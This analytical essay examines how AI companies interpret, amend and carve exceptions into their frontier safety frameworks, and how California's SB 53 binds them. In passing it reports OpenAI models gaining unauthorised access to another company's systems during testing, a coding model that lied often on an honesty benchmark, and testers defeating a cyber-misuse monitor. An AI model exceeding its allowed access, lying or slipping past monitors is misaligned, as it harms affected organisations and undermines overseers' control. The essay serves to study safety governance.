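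These steps count against the view that Anthropic rewrote its policy so that it would never have to slow down. A six-week delay is a serious competitive setback when, as Amodei says, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a voluntary delay does not replace a commitment, because the company can end it at any time without having to meet a published standard.

### Amendment as an exception

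Version 3 was the largest of several amendments that relaxed a requirement. The earlier ones attracted less attention, and some were conveniently timed.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several failures to meet its exact terms (Anthropic). It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in one area its tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Version 2 of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the failures itself, but the revision made a requirement it had missed easier to meet.

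Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. The policy's changelog records this change, but the summary on the company's website does not. Version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It excluded employees with special access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from the list of potential thieves whom ASL-3 security had to stop.

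Anthropic's reason for the amendment concerned the danger itself, though an observer might call the change exemption shopping. Anthropic argued that the threat at that level came from many people having access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from a theft. By this reasoning, a few dishonest employees would make little difference. If that is right, the original rule was too broad and the amendment corrected it.

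The timing of version 3 raises a similar question. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. If one had, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3 removed both the threshold and the requirement. However, Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models without waiting to be certain that they had reached the threshold, and it published one on 10 February. This is some evidence against exemption shopping, because Anthropic was already doing much of the work that a company seeking an exemption would have wanted to avoid.

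Other amendments made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The July 2026 version requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report, though it also entitles fewer staff to see the complete one. It also makes the threshold for automated AI research harder to reach. The threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. Anthropic still declared four months later that it had reached the threshold, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed it by July. Anthropic would have been unlikely to make that declaration so soon if it had changed the definition only to avoid the threshold.

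The Frontier Safety Roadmap is even easier to change, because Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and not as "hard commitments". The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one goal early. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own filters that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, and it finished in October 2026.

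### Lighter safeguards for vetted users

Filters that block a terrorist's questions about a virus can also block a vaccine researcher's. Several companies therefore plan to give selected users a less restricted model. In its 2025 framework, for example, xAI said it might reserve a future model's full functions for trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

Anthropic's exception dates from version 2 of its safety framework. Models open to the general public had to withstand intensive attempts to defeat their safeguards, while models for trusted users, safety testing or the company's own staff needed a combination of access controls and monitoring. Anthropic planned to assess how trustworthy each outside partner was and how beneficial the intended use would be. Under version 2.2, it also had to show that its other controls, such as checking users and keeping logs, gave "equivalent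 levels of assurance".

Drone operators had to meet a similar test of equivalence to get their waivers. The exception suits a laboratory that needs to study dangerous viruses, but a company has a commercial reason to extend it to a large customer who merely finds the filters annoying. Version 3.4 lists exemptions for trusted users among the protections that Anthropic will maintain, but it doesn't repeat the test. Anthropic has promised that its measures will remain at least as robust, so it may still apply the test. Neither version requires it to publish how many users are exempt.

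Outsiders can observe Anthropic's own employees less than any other group. For models that reach the automated research threshold, Anthropic's policy recommends controls on internal use strong enough to restrain even the chief executive. But this is one of the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic has not committed to follow unilaterally.

### Which exception costs the company least

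Version 3.4 contains another exception, which concerns safeguards described in Risk Reports. Anthropic must either follow the description or track any noteworthy departure and report it, generally in a later Risk Report. It should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk, but this does not apply to temporary changes.

| Exception | Who decides | What the company must show | Who learns of it | How long it lasts |
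|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's competitor clause (version 2.2) | Not stated, probably the board | A rival is at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards and endangers the world | The public, through an acknowledgement of the overall risk | No stated limit |
| OpenAI's competitor clause (2025) | OpenAI | The risk landscape has changed, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and its safeguards stay ahead of the rival's | The public | No stated limit |
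| Anthropic's marginal risk analysis (version 3.4) | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and why the benefits justify going ahead | The public, through a Risk Report with some material removed | Until the next report, due in three to six months |
| Anthropic's interim measures (version 2.2) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A faster or simpler measure gives the same assurance as the full standard | The board and the trust | Until the full safeguards are ready |
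| Anthropic's trusted users (version 2.2) | Not stated | Other controls give equivalent assurance | Nobody outside the company and the user | No stated limit |
| Anthropic's departure from a reported safeguard (version 3.4) | Not stated | Nothing, if the change is temporary | The public, generally in a later report | No stated limit |
| Anthropic's amendment of its policy (version 3.4) | The board, after consulting the trust | Nothing | The public, through the new text and a list of changes | Until the next amendment |

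The exception for departing from a reported safeguard is the least burdensome one for a brief relaxation. Suppose a filter slows an important product and Anthropic weakens it for a month. The policy names no one who must approve this, and the public might not hear of it for several months. Anthropic's separate promise to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards still limits how much it could weaken the filter. The exception also has a sound use, since any security team sometimes has to switch off a faulty control at short notice and explain afterwards.

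Amending the policy is the easiest way to relax a major requirement for the long term. The marginal risk analysis needs the trust's approval, but an amendment needs only the board's, after it has consulted the trust. If the trust refused to approve an analysis, the board could in principle amend the policy to remove the need for that approval. The company also doesn't need evidence about competitors to make an amendment, and doesn't have to justify it again in the next report. Anthropic may now publish a change on the day it takes effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish beforehand.

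The main drawback of an amendment is bad publicity, which depends on how much people notice. Version 3 reduced critics' trust in Anthropic. Using the competitor clause might have reduced it more, because the company would have had to say that AI, including its own, had become seriously dangerous and that it was lowering its safeguards anyway. Such a statement would be even harder for a publicly traded company, which Anthropic has been since November 2026. A series of small amendments, each presented as a clarification, would attract less attention than either Version 3 or use of the clause.

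## How companies have applied their own thresholds

A company needs an exception to its safety framework only if the strict rule applies. If it concludes that a model is below a capability threshold, or that crossing the threshold does not require a particular safeguard, it can proceed without invoking a competitor clause or amending the framework. This is another case of self-classification, and here the company also wrote the categories. That may be one reason why no company appears to have used a competitor clause.

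Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from one watchdog, the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents its main findings. The project looks for breaches and doesn't record releases where companies applied their rules strictly, so its list can't be used to estimate how common lenient readings are. The individual cases are still informative, especially where the companies' own documents confirm the facts.

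### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its framework. There is a dispute over what that threshold required when OpenAI's own staff used the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) pairs each threshold with a risk and a set of safeguards. One entry for High cyber capability, which covers large-scale use inside the company, reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". Such safeguards protect against a model that works against its developers, for instance by sabotaging their research. The entry doesn't mention autonomy, but in the risk description beside it, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine the company's management of every other risk, "in conjunction with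 a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model. The company said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that this model had such autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, proxy tests and internal experts supported this judgement. The experts included the Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework.

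The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, came to the same view in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*.

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics allow. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the risk depends on autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard is unnecessary. A reader also noticed the ambiguity long before OpenAI had reason to rely on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the 2025 text was new, lists misalignment safeguards as "probably" required at High cyber capability, with a footnote saying they may apply only together with long-range autonomy. The commentary describes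 OpenAI as very untrustworthy on AI safety, so bias in the company's favor is unlikely to explain the footnote.

Another part of the framework suggests that the cyber entry does not depend on autonomy. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a response to long-range autonomy in any model that is High in any tracked category. If the cyber entry also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that provision. OpenAI could answer that the framework lists this response only as "potential", while the cyber entry is a firm requirement.

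Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide whether the model is autonomous, and the company had weaker support for that decision. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. Mowshowitz argues that a company that can't rule out a capability should treat it as present. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity, applying the High label because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. In the same document, it reversed the burden of proof for autonomy, treating a lack of evidence as grounds for not applying the safeguards.

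The test results don't establish what the model could do. OpenAI saw signs of improved "long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a test by the security company Irregular. The framework's definition is also demanding, since it requires the model to manage a whole attack alone and deceive people where necessary. OpenAI may well have been right about the model but unable to demonstrate it.

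The company had at least four ways to proceed.

| Option | What it involved | Difficulty for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Put misalignment safeguards in place | A report showing that oversight, alignment or restrictions on the model reduced the risk enough | Its monitoring did not work in real time, and OpenAI accepted that this would be inadequate for such a report |
| Argue in a safeguards report that the model lacked autonomy | Documented evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess | It had no robust test of autonomy |
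| Amend the framework before release | A new public text | It would have narrowed the requirement just as a model first reached the threshold |
| Declare that the requirement did not apply | A note in the system card | Critics could dispute the reading |

The second option seems to fit OpenAI's position best. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can support a misalignment safeguards report, so the company could have accepted that the rule applied and satisfied it with the argument it was already making. Instead it chose the last option, which required less. That is some evidence of exemption shopping, but the motive is unproven. OpenAI said it had only recently noticed the problem with the wording, and the Safety Advisory Group had apparently considered autonomy anyway. A company trying to hide a lapse would have had little reason to publish the note,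 since outsiders might not have noticed anything missing.

OpenAI released the model based on its own interpretation of its framework. California's law on frontier AI requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in a future version of the framework.

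### Google's updated Deep Think

In Google's case, the question was whether an improved product needed a new risk assessment. Under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a later version of a model gets one if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard scientific problems. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

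Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had conducted additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says Google's corrected position was that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework, and that Google promised to share the extra tests shortly.

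A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had first appeared in that Deep Think release. This is hard to reconcile with Google's first answer. Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

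Google could defend its reading by arguing that part of the gap may come from comparing a special reasoning mode with an ordinary model. It could also argue that skill at abstract puzzles may be weak evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But the rule refers to performance in general, and it is hard to call an increase immaterial when the score more than doubled.

Google says it did extra testing, so denying that the rule applied doesn't seem to have saved it much work. The denial mainly spared Google from having to publish anything at launch. Calvin complained that this creates bad incentives, because a company that discloses risks gets scrutiny while one that says nothing avoids it. The contrast with OpenAI partly supports him, since OpenAI's critics built much of their case from its own system card, while Google's critics had no such document.

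According to a summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, the model had reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capability but not the critical level above it. If Deep Think used the same core, a system near that alert level could have been in public use for a week before Google disclosed the result.

Google has since made the trigger more explicit. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduced "material capability change assessments", which help to decide whether a new model version has improved enough to matter. Google DeepMind (2025) dates v3.1 to April 2026, two months after the Deep Think release, in a note added to its earlier announcement of the framework. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

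### xAI's honesty threshold

A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument about whether a model has crossed it, but a company can still argue that the threshold doesn't cover the model. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that, in Gallagher's account, barred deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had scored 71.9%. xAI justified this by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

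Gallagher, the source for these figures, objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. xAI's view has some merit, since a general honesty test may poorly predict how a model edits software. But that would justify giving coding models a more suitable test, not releasing one without any honesty limit. Programmers also need to know whether a coding assistant is telling the truth when it says it has run a program's tests.

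If the framework contained no exception for coding models, xAI was closer to breaking its rule than to shopping among exceptions. Gallagher classifies the case as "ignoring the rules", which seems fair on the facts given.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives it an "honesty rate" of 49% and places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% was the share of lies. A result so close to the limit is what bunching would look like, but one model could land there by chance. A developer that improves a model until it passes is also doing what a threshold is supposed to make it do.

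### Anthropic's change to its insider wording

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard days before first putting it into effect, and called the change a minor revision. The old text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the influence of a government.

A critic could conclude that the company found it couldn't meet its own standard and lowered it in time. Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, says there was confusion inside the company about what the old wording required. Some staff thought the standard required stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had always thought it required less.

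By that account, Anthropic's amendment resolved an ambiguity in favor of the reading the company could meet, much as OpenAI did nine months later. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic published the new text before relying on it. Part of Calvin's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Publishing first doesn't prove that the narrower rule was right, but it lets outsiders compare the two texts without guessing what the company meant.

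In an earlier case, in 2024, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy with an evaluation it considered stronger. The old policy could be interpreted as requiring an amendment first, so Anthropic listed the change among its own shortfalls and said it would try to clarify ambiguities in advance.

The same review disclosed that some of Anthropic's tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as giving it several attempts or having it reason step by step. A model that underperforms in testing looks further from a threshold than it is, which could keep a strict rule from ever applying, even if everyone reads it correctly. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

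### Pressure on the people who decide

Karnofsky has given the most direct account of how a costly rule affects these judgements. He describes, in the passage that Gallagher quotes, "an enormous amount of pressure" under Anthropic's old policy to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities. He thought that the slowdown or pause required at the higher thresholds would do serious commercial damage for little public benefit. But he doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

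He was in a good position to know, but both parts of his statement suit him. He cited the pressure as one reason to remove the obligation to pause, and his claim that it led to no bad decision defends his colleagues' judgement. Outsiders can't easily check either part.

Such pressure can also affect a decision without anyone acting in bad faith. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating junior research work, but conceded that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An honest assessor who faces a close call could lean, without noticing, away from an answer they know might halt the company's main product.

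Rivals provide some scrutiny. Mowshowitz reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI publicly criticised the improvised way Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. Calvin accepted the criticism and replied that it applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's own finding on autonomy.

Companies have decided several close calls in the way that was more burdensome for them, which should rarely happen if pressure is deciding the outcome.

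### Thresholds that companies treated as crossed

In the first example, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was strict about the model's cyber capability but lenient about its autonomy in the same document. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three cyber benchmarks. It completed 80% of the simulated attacks in one set, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded such results as necessary but not sufficient for the High label, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. It could have argued that nobody had shown the model to be High, but it applied the label anyway. Mowshowitz praised the decision.

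The label required OpenAI to monitor conversations about cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only about 24% of the model responses that the monitor flagged belonged in the risky categories. These false alarms affect legitimate customers. People who often use the riskier functions must also verify their identity. In March 2026, OpenAI extended the High cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

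OpenAI has been similarly cautious about biology, treating the whole GPT-5 series as High for biological and chemical risk although the evidence it published for GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. Every model it compared beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments, but none matched the median expert on open-ended questions about published laboratory protocols.

Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Karnofsky says the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons-related misuse was low.

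A company can apply a threshold strictly and still be lenient about which safeguards it accepts. During OpenAI's tests of its new monitor, outside testers found six methods that defeated it across every sample request, and the UK AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these results should not block the release, partly because the monitor was only one layer of protection and the company could still detect and ban abusive users. Mowshowitz took the results as a sign that the defences were far behind a determined attacker.

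Both companies erred on the side of caution in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, but took a narrow view of what they then had to do. OpenAI accepted the High label but not the misalignment safeguards, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 just after narrowing its security standard. Both also had safeguards against misuse ready, OpenAI after months of preparation. Perhaps companies declare a threshold crossed when they are ready to meet the requirements. A better test is how a company applies a threshold that would require something it isn't ready to do.

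### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced that test in August 2026. When a model reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from only a general goal.

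OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that, as precautions, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and the company was holding back its largest planned training run. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and said the company had delayed parts of the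 development and release. The model went on general release on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI announced on preliminary evidence that it might have reached the threshold, before it had finished testing and before much of its research environment met the new requirements. This is the clearest evidence that companies do not always deny reaching thresholds that bring burdensome requirements.

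It is less clear how much of the delay the framework caused. In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to another company's systems during internal testing. OpenAI responded to that incident, not to the Critical finding, by pausing some of its most important training for two weeks, including some for Astra. The incident also drew close attention to the company's models. In terms of the cost formula, this made a claim that Astra was safely below the threshold more likely to be challenged publicly and more damaging if the challenge succeeded. OpenAI might have made the same declaration without the incident, but the Astra case can't be used to show that.

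OpenAI also let workloads on the model continue if they met the stronger controls. That is a reasonable way to apply a rule meant to prevent unsafe development, and the duty to halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards. Read literally, though, the framework has no exception for workloads that are already secure enough. OpenAI also said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company still described a revision as a future step.

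### Whether the declaration came late

Two weeks before the first announcement about Astra, several critics were asking whether OpenAI already had a Critical model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying that one of the models in the July incident looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. If OpenAI did already have a Critical model, the duty to halt development had begun before the company acknowledged it.

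Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the critics. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the July incident met that condition. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it was conducting a review. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that Astra had not been involved in the incident. Two other models had been, and OpenAI said it had assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It gave no level for the other, a more capable, unreleased model, which left the critics' question about that model unanswered. The training pause after the incident probably reduced the practical effect of any late designation, though it didn't cover all development.

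OpenAI had said of GPT-5.3-Codex in February that misalignment safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Johnston also argued that, on the company's own reading, the safeguards were now required because the models in the July incident had reportedly worked on their own for days.

OpenAI's later statements partly support his point. The company acknowledged that before the incident it had monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run and test in which models used tools. Based on retrospective testing, it also believes that the safeguards it then applied to its public products would have prevented the incident. That doesn't show that a misalignment safeguards report in February would have closed the gap in internal safeguards, since the report would have covered an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes two measures the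 company introduced for Astra: an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and monitoring of the model's complete reasoning and actions.

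## Which safety document becomes legally binding

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, makes it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own safety framework. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company that already has a detailed safety policy can write a second document to comply with the law and keep the detailed one voluntary. Anthropic did this in December 2025, and OpenAI has since done the same.

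Writing a second document lets a company decide which of its promises carry a legal penalty. This isn't an exception in the usual sense, because it doesn't lift any duty. In the cost formula, a promise that appears only in the voluntary document has no fine.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A developer must publish and follow a framework only if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a company from splitting up to stay under the limit. A well-funded newcomer with no revenue could train a frontier model without a framework, but it would have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents and publishing basic facts about each model it releases.

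Under California's SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law doesn't set a threshold or name a safeguard. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company must follow the plan it describes, but the plan doesn't have to meet a minimum standard.

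A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It can make changes, including ones that weaken the framework, without permission or advance notice.

Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue. Gallagher compares that maximum with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million about every 26 minutes. Violations may also be hard to discover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

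A fine this small can't alone explain why a company would want fewer promises in its binding document. A lawsuit, or a public finding that the company broke the law, would probably hurt it more than the fine. The law also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a violation, and each binding promise gives them a specific commitment whose breach they can report.

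A federal standard can replace only one of the law's duties, the reporting of critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule violates California law. Because the federal rule must meet this standard, developers have little to gain from switching. No similar provision lets a federal standard replace the safety framework requirement, although Congress could override the whole law. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

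### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains the company's own policy for the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond what the law requires.

| Clause | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Halt development at the Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Do not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce the risk enough |
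| Required safeguards | A set for each threshold | "Appropriate" measures, with none assigned to a particular risk tier |
| Internal use | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cyber capability, though OpenAI says only for autonomous models | Covered "in some cases", for risks from a model that gets around oversight |
| Competitor clause | Yes | None |

The top cyber tier in the newer, binding document, the Frontier Governance Framework, describes almost the same abilities as the Critical threshold in the older one. But the new framework does not include the duty to halt that applied to Astra in August 2026. OpenAI could continue developing a model in that tier and release it if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

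The binding rule on withholding is broader in that it applies at every tier. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. It calls the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment", which would be hard for an Attorney General to prove wrong. It would be easier to prove a breach of a rule that requires a particular safeguard at a particular threshold.

The rule may also do little to limit internal use. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so OpenAI's employees could use a model that it hasn't deployed. OpenAI writes that it may approve internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it would otherwise refuse, but doesn't require it to. The gap matters because companies use their strongest models internally first. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced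 hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it.

The binding document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no competitor clause, so OpenAI can't cite a careless rival as a reason to relax its duties under it. This makes it stricter than the voluntary document on that point. The practical effect is probably small, because the framework requires no particular safeguards and a competitor clause would have little to relax.

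SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026. The Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate for the period before the Frontier Governance Framework appeared. The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as binding in February, when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the Frontier Governance Framework is undated and doesn't name a predecessor, so the Preparedness Framework's legal status at that time is an inference.

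If the inference is right, OpenAI's change of document meant that the rule requiring a developer to follow its framework no longer covered the disputed promise. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require misalignment safeguards at any particular level of cyber capability, so the same dispute could not arise under it. OpenAI may have learned from the dispute that detailed promises are risky. It may also have already planned to write one document for both California and Europe, since it now uses the framework for both.

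### Anthropic's two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices the company already followed, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The company announced that this framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

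Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's summary is consistent with this. It says the framework includes a tiered system for evaluating models and explains the company's "approach to mitigations". The table compares the two descriptions with the current voluntary text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

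| Clause | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic and Gallagher describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Delay if Anthropic leads the field, or if every rival with a highly capable model has stronger protection | Neither mentions such a duty |
| Required safeguards | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | An approach to safeguards, none of them binding according to Gallagher |
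| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskiest internal models | Covers sabotage by AI and loss of control |
| Competitor clause | Commitments to do more that depend on rivals, and a marginal risk analysis | Neither mentions one |
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | Also cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation |

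The blanks in the last column are weak evidence that the Frontier Compliance Framework lacks those clauses, because short descriptions can leave clauses out. Gallagher's statement about safeguards is stronger evidence because it is a direct claim about the text. The statement comes from a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, but Anthropic could easily rebut it by pointing to a binding safeguard.

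The voluntary policy also requires more public disclosure about internal models than the law does. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Under SB 53, a developer sends the state summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

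SB 53 does not specify what a developer should reveal about internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list that includes how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to training systems a human expert reviews. Two companies could both comply with SB 53 even if only one disclosed this information.

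The difference between Anthropic's two documents was greatest in the first weeks of 2026, when the voluntary policy still contained the duty to pause. Anthropic narrowed it in February by dropping that duty. Gallagher sees a pattern in which the company first kept its strictest promise out of the binding document and then removed it from the voluntary one.

Making the Responsible Scaling Policy binding would probably not have preserved the pause. Anthropic could still have rewritten the policy as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway. But if the policy had been binding, the Attorney General could have sued Anthropic for any breach during the eight weeks before the rewrite.

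In its December announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their safety commitments "quietly". That is accurate for commitments in a company's legal framework, although the law ensures only that changes to them are public. It doesn't require a company to explain why it dropped a promise from a voluntary policy.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that SB 53 defines risks differently from their own policies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Anthropic uses the term for more extreme harms, such as threats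 to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to dangerous models below them.

Because of these differences, Anthropic's voluntary policy would not have been enough for the law. Its thresholds don't cover cyberattacks, which California's definition includes. But Anthropic could have submitted the policy with a supplement on cyberattacks, or copied the policy's safeguards into the new document. The difference in definitions explains why Anthropic needed more text for the law, but not why the legal text would contain fewer commitments.

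The companies also want to be able to promise more in a voluntary policy than the law requires, and the design of SB 53 partly supports their argument. The law penalizes a developer for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a weak one. Suppose that one company promises 20 specific safeguards and puts 18 in place, while another promises "appropriate" safeguards and puts 10 in place. The first could face two penalties of up to $1 million each, and the second might face none. If every public promise were binding, the first company would have a reason to promise less next year, whereas a voluntary policy lets it set higher goals without legal risk.

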